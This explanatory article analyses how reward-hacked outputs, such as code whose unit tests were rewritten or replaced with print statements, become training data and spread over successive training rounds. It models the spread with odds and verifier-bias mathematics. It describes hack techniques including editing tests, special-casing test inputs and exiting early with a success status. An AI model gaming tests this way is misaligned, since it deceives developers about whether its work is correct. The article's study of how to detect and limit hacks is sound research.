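# Reward hacking that accumulates over training rounds: how hacked outputs become the next round's training data

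## How training in rounds works and where a hack can be carried over

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on the measure its developers train it with but fails at the task they intended. Developers train large language models in repeated rounds, and much of the material for each round comes from earlier models, including example answers, comparisons between answers, grades, and even the exercises. An output that scored well because of a flaw in the scoring can therefore become training data for the next model. Whether such hacks accumulate or disappear over successive rounds depends on how each round uses material from earlier ones.

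A coding model might write a solution to a programming problem along with a few unit tests, which are short programs that run the solution and compare its results with the expected ones. If a test fails, the model can fix the solution or change the test's expected result to match what the solution returns. Either way, the test then passes, the pipeline stores the exchange as a success, and the next model trains on it. If the original test was correct and the model changed it, the training set now contains an example of cheating labeled as a good answer.

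*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that could carry a hack into the training data. Meta had Llama 3 write programming problems, solutions and unit tests, producing about one million dialogues. After a failed test, the model could fix its code or "modify its unit tests to accommodate the generated code", and only dialogues that passed every check entered the training set. Allowing changes to the tests makes sense because a model-written test can be wrong. But a passing dialogue gets the same label whether the model fixed a faulty test or weakened a correct one. Meta reported that about 20% of solutions were wrong at first and then self-corrected, but this figure does not separate repaired code from loosened tests.

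Small models can learn to rewrite tests when doing so raises their reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming exercises. They gave the models write access to the function that runs the tests, without prompting them to use it. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing all tests earned another 3. For the first ten or so training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but kept real checks in them, which their own solutions failed. Then they mostly attempted the problems. From about step 25, they replaced the checks with print statements, which cannot fail, and this hack dominated the rest of the training. The outcome depended on how much reward the models got from legitimate solutions. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests,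 while the 3-billion-parameter model solved fewer and went back to rewriting tests. Wu and Tang stress that production systems do not typically give models such access. They also did not train a later model on the hacked model's outputs.

### Proxy reward, true reward and hacks

Developers cannot write down everything they want from an answer, so they train on something they can compute, such as a learned score or the result of a test suite. What they want is the true reward, and what they compute is the proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in these terms. They start from the policy, which for a language model means the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Every policy π has an expected score J(π) under each reward. The two rewards are hackable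 if there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

so that moving from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1, and a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner values their work at 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur.

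Over all stochastic policies, only a constant proxy, or one that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, escapes the condition. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the condition is too restrictive to be useful, and a good definition should also set a level of true reward below which optimising the proxy counts as hacking.

For repeated training, it is more convenient to define a hack as a single output than as a policy, because datasets store outputs. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a code solution as a hack when it scores above one threshold on the training tests and below another on a gold test suite that training never uses. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are hacks, and selecting outputs by reward can raise it from one round to the next.

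### The training methods

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. All later training is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These methods differ in where they reinforce a hack.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), every token in the set has a coefficient of 1. SFT doesn't check the quality of the answers, which was judged when the examples were chosen. Often a program chooses them. In rejection sampling, a model generates several answers to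 each prompt, a scorer ranks them or marks them right or wrong, and the developers fine-tune on the answers it accepts. Accepted answers have a coefficient of 1 and rejected ones 0, so an accepted hack counts as much as a genuine solution.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a learned scorer between people and the policy. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The policy then generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights towards the higher scores. The usual objective is

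E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for prompts x and outputs y. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, and β sets the price of moving. For Llama 2, Meta set β to 0.01 in the smaller models and 0.005 in the larger ones, and its developers write in *Llama 2* (2023) that the penalty helped to reduce reward hacking. The reward model remains the weak part. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that it learns from very little feedback and so assigns wrong values to inputs it did not see in training. An optimiser that looks for high scores will tend to find the ones that are too high.

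Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs and skips the separate reward model. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training increases

β · log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)],

which means that the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both. The flaw to exploit now sits in the labels. If annotators preferred a hacked answer because it looked convincing, DPO trains on that preference directly.

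Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned scorer with a verifier, an automatic check such as answer matching in mathematics or unit tests in programming. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the typical set-up for coding tasks on whole repositories. The environment holds an old version of a project, a description of an issue, and hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass once the issue is fixed. The reward comes from running those tests on the agent's final state or proposed patch. Known hacks include editing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and ending the program early with a success status.

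### Rounds, and the three time scales

In production, developers repeat these methods over several rounds. Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 cover older models but document the process well. For Llama 2, the developers trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. At each stage they sampled several answers per prompt from the most recent model, scored them with the best reward model they had, and treated the top answer as the "new gold standard" for fine-tuning. Annotators also compared outputs from the newer models, and the developers used those comparisons to train a better reward model. Llama 3 went through six rounds. In each, the developers generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt with a recent model, usually the best checkpoint from the previous round, and used the reward model to select one. They then trained with SFT, followed by DPO. Most of the training data was model-generated.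 In the early rounds the developers noticed that the data had too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, and they wrote rules to remove or rebalance them.

Newer pipelines follow the same outline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, describes the frontier recipe as a loop. Its example is the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with a small SFT stage, then reinforcement learning, then another SFT stage on the best outputs of the resulting model, and then reinforcement learning again.

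Training in rounds involves three overlapping time scales, and a hack behaves differently on each. The shortest is the gradient step, a single update of the weights. Meta trained the Llama 2 models for 200 to 400 iterations of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), with 512 outputs in each. An iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a full run took 18 to 37 hours. Wu and Tang's models learned their print-statement hack on this time scale.

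A round is one cycle of generating outputs, scoring or labelling them, and training on the result. Rounds take time, in part because people have to supply labels. For Llama 2, the annotations arrived in weekly batches. The pause between rounds is the natural time to look at the data, as Meta did with the emojis.

A model generation is one model in a sequence of releases. The reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 came out a year apart, but by 2026 releases were close enough together that training on one could begin before anybody had diagnosed problems in the previous one. This happened at OpenAI after a reward signal meant to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality happened to favour words for goblins and other creatures. Rogero (2026) summarises in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* how models learned to mention creatures and the company fine-tuned new models on their outputs. According to OpenAI's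 *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the creatures became more frequent again. A word habit does little harm, but a hack in code that nobody reads would have been harder to notice.

### The four carriers

A hack can carry over most directly through the weights, because a round that starts from the previous round's checkpoint inherits whatever that checkpoint learned. *ReSAIL* (2026), a method for training text agents on their own attempts at tasks, runs three cycles, carrying the final parameters forward each time and replacing the whole training corpus with new attempts. Meta instead started every new RLHF version of Llama 2 from the base model and carried over data from earlier rounds. Neither design removes a hack by itself, since a hacked policy would generate the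 new data in ReSAIL's design, and its old outputs would remain in the training set in Llama 2's.

Stored examples can be reused in training long after the model that produced them has been replaced. Up to RLHF-V3, Meta fine-tuned each Llama 2 version only on samples from the version before. V3 was worse than earlier versions at composing rhymes, so Meta began adding top-scoring samples from all prior iterations, which fixed the problem. The same change would have kept any hack in the training data for longer. A flawed answer from V1 could return in the data for V4 if it still ranked near the top.

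A hack can carry over through the judge, either a reward model or a model used as a grader, if the judge applies a mistaken standard. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model in every round on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. A bad label from the first round would drop out of the DPO data but keep affecting the reward model through the last round. Meta also used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade code for later ones. The grader gave one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only samples that earned both. Meta's general quality filter kept an example if either the reward model or a Llama grader rated it highly, so a hacked output needed a high rating from only one of them, and the two often disagreed.

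Opinions differ on whether repeatedly updating a judge keeps it accurate. The Llama 2 developers compared their reward model with a more general one, saw no divergence, and guessed that the repeated updates helped prevent it. Because the check compared two reward models, it is weak evidence that people would have agreed with the scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. The two views are compatible. Llama 2's reward model received new human comparisons of the latest models' outputs, which can expose an exploit. A judge that learns only from earlier models' verdicts lacks this source of correction.

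Tasks are the easiest carrier for developers to overlook, because they preserve the opportunity for a hack rather than the hack itself. If a model writes a problem with a test that is too lenient, and both enter the task pool, every later policy meets the same lenient test, even if its weights and examples are free of hacks. Tasks built by people have similar flaws. Developers usually make a coding environment by copying a full repository and resetting it to an earlier commit, which can leave the real fix in the later history. *Coding or Cheating?* studies agents that recover the fix from the environment instead of working it out. Beam's developers removed the later history from their repository images for this reason (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). They also ran each patch in a separate environment, so that changes an agent made to its own environment could not carry over directly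 into the verifier.

Suppose developers discover a hack at the end of a run and delete the checkpoint. For Wu and Tang's models, this would be enough to remove the hack, as long as nobody had kept the outputs for training and the next run did not grant the same write access. It would not have been enough for Llama 2, because Meta did rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned all the smaller ones on the selected outputs. If those outputs had contained a hack, the smaller models would have learned it as an example of a good answer, without the reward model ever having scored their own outputs.

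### How this differs from model collapse

Repeated training on model outputs can also go wrong with no reward in the loop. Researchers call this model collapse: models that train on the outputs of their predecessors lose diversity and in bad cases degrade sharply. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, analyse a loop in which each model trains on a mixture of real data, with share α, and synthetic data from the previous model. One term of their bound on the error after i generations is proportional to

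(1 − (1 − α)^i) / α.

With almost no real data, this term approaches i, so the error adds up generation by generation. With 10% real data, the term is about 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. A constant share of real data is therefore enough to keep it bounded.

Model collapse happens because each model copies the last one imperfectly and is most likely to lose its rare outputs. Reward hacking comes from selecting outputs by score, which can make a rare output common when copying alone would have lost it. Adding real data helps less with reward hacking than with collapse. It dilutes the hacked examples but leaves the flawed scoring in place, so the next batch of accepted outputs will have the same fault.

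Meta found that training the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own generated data did not help and could even make it worse. It then used execution feedback as a "source of truth", running the generated code and keeping what passed its tests for the model to learn from. The model could also change the tests in this procedure, so a remedy for the problems of training on self-generated data can make reward hacking possible.

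## How selection by reward raises the share of hacked outputs

A flawed scorer lets hacks into the next round's training data, but their share grows only if selection favours them over correct outputs. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a typical training loop in which developers run many instances of a model, carry the rewarded ones into the next round and drop the rest. The paper's analysis uses only how often each action earns a reward in each situation, and leaves open who gives the reward and by what criteria. With the same simplification, we can follow a hack over many rounds using a few lines of algebra.

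### The odds model

Suppose that the accepted outputs of a round are all either hacks or correct, with a hacked share of q. The odds of a hack are q/(1 − q), so a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Let a be the hacks' advantage, the factor by which one round of selection and training increases hacks relative to correct outputs. The next round's share q′ then satisfies

q′/(1 − q′) = a · q/(1 − q),

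and after t rounds the odds have changed by a factor of a^t. Hacks spread if a is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. This is an illustrative model. In a real pipeline a would not be constant, since the policy and often the scorer change between rounds.

With a = 2, the odds that an accepted output is hacked double each round, from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven rounds. The hacked share rises from 1% to only 7.5% in the first three rounds, but passes one half in the seventh, when it goes from 39% to 56%. After ten rounds it is 91%.

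Even if only one accepted output in a thousand is a hack at the start, hacks become the majority in round ten, only three rounds later than before. A hack must appear at least once to be selected, but large training runs make that likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes more than 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, in four weeks of reinforcement learning. With that many attempts, a hack with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would appear about a hundred times.

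A pass/fail verifier can give hacks no advantage over correct outputs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are hacks, 300 are correct and 690 fail. The verifier accepts the 310 hacks and correct outputs, and supervised fine-tuning gives each of them the same weight. If the next model reproduces the accepted set exactly, it writes one hack for every 30 correct outputs, and the verifier accepts everything. The ratio stays at 1 to 30 in every later round, which is the case a = 1.

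Hacks still become more frequent in this example, from 10 per thousand outputs to 32, because selection has removed the failures. Correct outputs rise from 300 to 968 for the same reason. Both roughly triple, so the increase in hacks alone does not show that selection favours hacking over correct outputs.

### Where an advantage comes from

Graded scores can give hacks an advantage. Many pipelines rank several answers and keep the best one, so an answer has to outscore the others as well as pass. Suppose a pipeline keeps the best of ten answers, and the scorer rates every hack above every correct answer. The pipeline then keeps a hack whenever the ten include one. If 1% of answers are hacks, this happens for 9.6% of prompts, and after another round hacks make up 63% of the training set. For Llama 3, Meta kept at most one answer in ten. Selection this strong, though useful when the scores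 are right, spreads a hack within a few rounds when they are wrong.

Even pass/fail scoring can favour hacks if they pass more often than genuine attempts. The 1-to-30 example assumed that the next model copies particular outputs, but models also learn general methods from their examples and may apply them to new problems with mixed success. If attempts to cheat pass 90% of the time and genuine attempts pass 45%, each round doubles the odds of cheating, so a = 2. The gap in pass rates tends to be widest on problems the model can rarely solve. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that, on easier problems, only the weaker of their two models went back to rewriting tests.

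Attempts to penalise hacking can also change which hacks have the advantage. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that makes mistakes can reinforce the hacks it misses.

A further advantage comes from reuse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on why reinforcement learning with a verifier makes models lose variety in their problem-solving strategies, contains a derivation of how one training step changes the probability of an output. Leaving out the noise terms, the change is proportional to

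π(i) · Σ_j π(j) · K_ij · A_j,

where π(i) is the current probability of output i, A_j is how much better than average output j scored, and K_ij measures how strongly training on j affects i. Biologists use a similar formula, the replicator equation, for types that multiply according to how common and how successful they are. The coefficient K_ij adds something that the odds model leaves out, since an output can gain from reward that other outputs earned.

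Transfer between tasks probably helps hacks that work on many of them. Replacing a unit test with a print statement makes almost any program pass, so reinforcing this hack on one problem should make it more likely on the next. A correct sorting routine is less useful for parsing dates. But skills such as careful debugging also transfer, and whether hacks or correct outputs benefit more depends on the tasks.

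The odds model also assumes that training passes on the selected outputs faithfully. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In each round of its experiments, a model generated interactions, a selection rule kept the successful ones, and the researchers trained the next model on them. Each new model was a fresh adapter (a small set of additional weights) on the same pretrained base. The researchers compared four training objectives on three starting datasets, tracking the success rate during collection and the score on a fixed set of 200 test items. The same objective performed differently on different starting datasets. Two pipelines with the same verifier could therefore have different values of a, and a value measured in one may not apply to the other.

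### How much clean data stops the growth

Developers can work against a hack's advantage by adding examples that they know to be free of hacks, such as answers that people wrote or checked. Suppose that a fraction m of each round's training data is clean in this sense. Selection first raises the hacked share to aq/(1 + (a − 1)q), and the clean examples then dilute it:

q′ = (1 − m) · aq / (1 + (a − 1)q).

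While hacks are rare, the denominator is close to 1, and each round multiplies their share by about (1 − m)a. If this product is above 1, hacks spread until they have fewer correct outputs left to displace, and selection then adds only as much as dilution removes. The share settles at

q* = ((1 − m)a − 1) / (a − 1).

With a = 2 and m = 0.3, hacks settle at 40%. They die out once m reaches 1 − 1/a, which is 0.5 for a = 2. The table gives other cases, all starting with hacks at 1%.

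| Advantage a | Hacks pass one half without clean data | Settled share with 10% clean data | Settled share with 30% clean data | Clean data at which hacks die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Round 49 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 1.5 | Round 12 | 70% | 10% | 33% |
| 2 | Round 7 | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | Round 4 | 87% | 60% | 75% |

Using 10% clean data therefore slowly eliminates a hack with a slight advantage but barely limits one with a large advantage. Dilution works better against model collapse, because copying errors have no advantage over accurate copies. In the odds model, having no advantage means a = 1. The hacked share then shrinks by a fraction m each round, so 10% clean data halves it in seven rounds.

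Adding clean data can also hide a problem for a while by slowing it down. With a = 2 and m = 0.3, the share takes eleven rounds to pass 20%, compared with five without clean data. If developers then stop adding clean data, the growth resumes at full speed. Fixing the scorer has a more lasting effect. If the fix lowers a to one half, the odds of 128 to 99 fall back to 1 to 99 in seven rounds, even with no clean data.

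The calculation assumes that the clean examples answer the same kinds of prompts as the hacks. Adding a million clean poems would raise m but do little about hacked unit tests, because the model would learn from the poems how to answer other prompts. For a hack in coding tasks, the relevant m is the clean fraction of the coding data, and perhaps only of the data for problems on which the hack works.

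### Retraining on curated outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) developed a theoretical counterpart to the odds model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They studied what happens when each new model trains on selected outputs from the previous one. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which produces four images for a prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains images picked this way. In their model, the generator produces K outputs, a curator picks one with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where r(x) is the reward of output x, and the next generator trains on the picks. The theory covers repeated rounds of retraining in which all or part of the dataset is replaced each time.

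When K is very large, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^r(x) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling affects hacks and correct outputs equally. If all hacks have reward r_H and all correct outputs have reward r_G, the odds of a hack therefore grow each round by a factor of

a = e^(r_H − r_G).

So the odds model is a special case, and a reward gap of about 0.69 gives a = 2. Choosing among fewer outputs weakens the selection. With the same gap, a rare hack has an advantage of about 1.33 when the curator picks one output out of two, 1.6 for one out of four, and 1.82 for one out of ten.

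Ferbach and colleagues proved that the expected value of e^r rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K · Var(e^r)/e^(r*),

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward within the first model's reach. The more the outputs differ in reward, the faster the average improves. Over many rounds the average approaches the maximum and the variance vanishes, because only outputs with the highest reward remain. The odds model shows the same pattern. Its growth is slow while almost all outputs are correct, fastest when hacks and correct outputs are both common, and slow again when few correct outputs are left.

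The proof assumes that each new model can represent any distribution and fits the curated data perfectly, that the reward has an upper limit and stays the same in all rounds, and that the first model already produces outputs at or near that limit with some probability. These are strong assumptions, and a real language model trained on a finite sample violates several of them. A rare enough hack may never appear in a sample, even if it would eventually dominate under the proof's assumptions.

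Ferbach and colleagues treat the reward as a description of what people prefer, so their title presents the result as good news. If the reward is only a proxy, the same theorem predicts that the model will maximise the proxy. Hacks that score above every correct output take over completely, however rare they are at first. If some correct outputs score above every hack, hacks disappear. If the two tie for the highest score, both survive in their original ratio, because the process converges to the first model's distribution restricted to the top-scoring outputs. The pass/fail example, with 1 hack to 30 correct outputs, is such a tie.

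Once all outputs earn the same top reward, further selection by that reward changes nothing, even if every output is a hack. To correct this later, developers would need a different score or new data to tell the outputs apart.

Repeated mild selection can add up to strong optimisation. Ferbach and colleagues showed that, for large K, t rounds of curated retraining give the same distribution as RLHF with a KL penalty of β = 1/t relative to the first model. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to optimising once with a tenth of the penalty that matches a single round. A developer who judged each round separately could find every change modest even as the model moved far from the first one.

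Mixing in real data limits how far the model drifts towards outputs that score highly on a proxy reward, but does not fully reverse the drift. When a fixed fraction of each round's data comes from a reference distribution, the KL divergence from that distribution stays bounded, but the expected value of e^r remains above its starting level in every later round. If the reference data contains hacks, they can never disappear entirely, because every round adds them again. Hacks can die out in the odds model because its clean data contains none.

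Ferbach and colleagues also tested the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used a classifier's confidence as the reward, and retraining amplified the classifier's biases. This result supports the direction of the effect predicted by the theory, in models that fit their data imperfectly. Because the experiment involved images and a mild kind of error, it is weak evidence of how fast a language model would pick up a coding hack.

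### When the verifier has a bias

Yes-or-no selection can also move a model towards a scorer's errors. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed rounds in which a model generates data, a verifier filters it, and a new model is trained on what remains. They used linear regression, where the model is a list of coefficients whose error can be measured exactly. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts data points that lie close enough to that estimate. Its bias is the distance between its estimate and the true coefficients, and its selectivity depends on the width of the range it accepts.

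Repeated retraining brings the model to the verifier's estimate, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". For example, suppose the true slope of a line is 2 and the verifier's estimate is 2.2. A model that starts with the right slope generates points scattered evenly around its line. The verifier rejects more points below the line than above it, because those below are further from its estimate. The remaining points are slightly too high on average, so the next model's slope is a little above 2. That model generates points around its steeper line, and selection raises the slope again. The drift stops at 2.2, where the verifier rejects equally many points on both sides.

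This verifier gives only yes-or-no answers, as in the 1-to-30 example, but here the filtering keeps having an effect. In the earlier example, the new model copied the accepted set exactly, so it produced no more failures for the verifier to reject. A regression model can only fit a line and add fresh noise around it, so it produces new points to reject in every round. Language models are probably somewhere in between, since they can memorise particular answers but also generalise from them.

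In the long run, the model's error equals the verifier's bias, so a model trained with an unbiased verifier converges to the truth. A biased verifier still improves a model that starts with a larger error than its own, but the gains level off before the model reaches the truth. If the model starts out more accurate than the verifier, repeated filtering eventually makes it worse, even if the first rounds improve it by removing noise. Making the verifier more or less selective changes how fast the model converges but not where it ends up.

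In experiments with larger models, Yi and colleagues found a loop that helped. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered outputs. It eventually produced sharp digits, comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, while retraining without a filter severely degraded the results. The first generator had much to gain from the verifier because it had been trained on so few real images. Tests of a language model with 135 million parameters on summarising news articles also supported the theory.

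The theorem assumes a fixed verifier, normally distributed noise, and synthetic inputs arranged so that each coefficient can be analysed separately. It also treats the verifier's bias as a single shift of the whole estimate. The regression model is the closer analogy for a grader with a general bias, such as one towards long answers. The odds model is a better fit for a coding verifier that classifies almost every program correctly but accepts one particular trick.

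### Growth within a reinforcement learning run

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new outputs after every few updates, so selection acts many times within a single round. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework is meant to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. A tendency to hack is one such trait, and the framework can be used to investigate what gives it an advantage in a particular run. Because the framework covers only training within a run, predicting accumulation would also require a description of how data passes between rounds.

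Moya, Thornley and Lin (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026) derived an exact condition under which hacks become more common when a pass/fail verifier supplies the reward. They treat training as gradient flow, an idealisation in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The verifier is fixed and accepts all correct outputs and some hacks. The results therefore apply to gradient steps without the noise of real training, and do not cover retraining on stored data.

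A rising hacked share does not always mean that the model is getting worse at the task. Let p be the fraction of outputs that the verifier accepts, so that p(1 − q) is the fraction that are correct. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 40%, correct outputs increase slightly, from 35% to 36%. If the hacked share rises to 45% instead, they fall to 33%. Moya and colleagues proved that a run contains two moments between which reward rises and correctness falls exactly when, at some point,

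p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

The left side is the loss of correct outputs as hacks replace them among accepted outputs, and the right side is the gain from turning rejected outputs into correct ones. Early in training, when many outputs still fail, the gain can offset the loss. The gain shrinks as acceptance approaches 100%, so a hack that seemed harmless at first can begin to reduce correctness.

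The condition for the hacked share itself to grow involves directions in the space of the model's weights. For hacks, correct outputs and rejected outputs, let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which a small change of the weights most increases the probability of each group, on a logarithmic scale. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. Accepted hacks push the weights towards more hacks, in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. This term is never negative. It also creates a feedback loop, because a larger hacked share means a stronger push, as long as the directions stay the same.

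The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when learning to produce correct outputs rather than rejected ones also favours hacks over correct outputs. Suppose that correct programs tend to handle a few special inputs separately, failing programs seldom do, and hacks consist only of special cases for the test inputs. Rewarding correct programs then teaches the model to write special cases, which makes hacks even more likely relative to correct programs. When leakage is negative, learning from correct outputs favours them over hacks, and the hacked share falls if this effect outweighs hack bias.

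The smallest possible example has one prompt and three answers (a hack, a correct answer and a rejected one), each with its own adjustable weight. Leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. Gradient flow amplifies whichever accepted answer is more common, although both earn the same reward. With a pass/fail verifier, the ratio of hacks to correct answers is therefore guaranteed to stay constant only when training copies accepted outputs in proportion to their frequency. Gradient steps with the same verifier can reduce a hack that starts out rare or entrench one that starts out common.

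The dividing line is not always at one half, because training a real model on one output changes the probabilities of many others. Moya and colleagues ran experiments with contextual bandits, simple problems in which a policy sees a situation, gives one response and receives a reward. When hacks started at 10% of accepted responses, correctness improved along with the reward. When they started at 30%, the hacked share grew, and correctness rose at first and then fell. When they started at 50%, correctness declined throughout. The verifier and its rewards did not distinguish hacks from correct responses in any of the three runs, so the starting share determined whether training went well.

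They also tried a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task of replacing digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. They then trained it for 20 iterations with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. At the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

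Hacks and correct answers earned the same reward in this experiment, so something else must explain why the hack succeeded. Copying a hint is easier than applying a set of replacement rules to every digit, which probably gave the hack a higher pass rate. Copying also works the same way for every prompt, so the model probably benefited more from reusing it. The researchers also designed the task to make hacking easy and included hacks in half of the acceptable demonstrations. A model that had seldom seen the hack might have learned to replace the digits instead.

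The result roughly indicates how large the advantage can be when a round includes reinforcement learning. If the fine-tuned model initially produced hacks and correct answers equally often, as in its demonstrations, the run raised the odds of a hack from 1:1 to about 44:1, so a is about 44 for that round in the odds model. If later rounds had the same advantage, nearly 98% of their training data would have to be clean for the hack to die out.

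## Hacked outputs kept as training examples

In repeated rejection sampling, a hack that passes the verifier becomes an example of a good answer for the next model.

### How the loop works

The method grew out of expert iteration, a 2017 technique that combined a policy with search. The search improved on the policy's choices, and the policy then learned to imitate the improved ones. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) brought a similar loop to language models in 2022. The model writes a step-by-step solution to each problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and the model trains on the solutions whose answers match.

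In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) developed a version called ReST-EM and tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models. For mathematics, they used the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition problems. In each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions to every problem, and a program gave each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned on the solutions with a reward of 1, using up to ten per problem, and the resulting model wrote the solutions for the next round. For programming, they drew 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from the APPS dataset and kept those that passed the test cases.

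Repeating the loop helped in mathematics. Test accuracy was 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. Further rounds lowered test performance even as training performance kept rising, which Singh and colleagues attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems.

If each model copied its accepted set exactly, the ratio of hacks to correct outputs would never change, as in the odds model when a = 1. In practice, the ratio also depends on how developers build the training set, especially how many outputs they keep per problem.

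### Restarting from the base model or continuing

After each round, developers can fine-tune the original base model again or continue from the latest model. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, call these resetting and accumulating, and note that published methods differ in which they use. STaR and ReST-EM both reset.

Resetting the model each round clears a hack from its weights, but the hack can return if developers keep old examples, as Meta did for Llama 2. In Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues' *V-STaR* (2024), every new generator starts from the pretrained model but trains on the original data and all solutions accepted so far. Suppose 40% of the accepted outputs in the first two rounds are hacks, and developers then repair the verifier so that round three adds none. If each round adds the same number of accepted outputs, hacks still make up 27% of the accumulated outputs after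 round three. To remove them, the developers would also have to run the repaired verifier on the old examples.

Neither variant clearly performs better. Singh and colleagues found that both did about equally well on APPS, but resetting transferred much better to HumanEval, another set of programming problems. Koh and colleagues found that accumulating did better on their reasoning tasks, raising STaR's average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. These comparisons measure accuracy, so they don't show which variant spreads hacks faster.

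### Hard prompts

A model that seldom hacks can still produce a training set with many hacks. Suppose developers have 1,000 easy prompts and 1,000 hard ones. The model hacks 1% of the time on both kinds of prompt. It succeeds honestly 60% of the time on easy prompts and never on hard ones. The developers draw 100 samples for each prompt and randomly keep one of the accepted outputs.

Practically every easy prompt has an accepted output. One accepted output in 61 is a hack, so about 16 of the 1,000 easy entries are hacks. For a hard prompt, the chance that 100 samples include at least one hack is

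1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4%.

About 634 hard prompts therefore supply an entry, and all of these entries are hacks. The training set has 1,634 entries, 650 (40%) of which are hacks. Anyone checking a random sample of the model's outputs would have found a hack rate of 1%.

The result depends heavily on the sampling rules, as the table shows for the same 2,000 prompts.

| Samples per prompt | Accepted outputs kept per prompt | Honest success on hard prompts | Hacks in training set | Correct outputs | Hacked share |
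|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 0% | 2,000 | 60,000 | 3% |
| 100 | Up to 10 | 0% | 1,164 | 9,836 | 11% |
| 100 | 1 | 0% | 650 | 984 | 40% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 112 | 984 | 10% |
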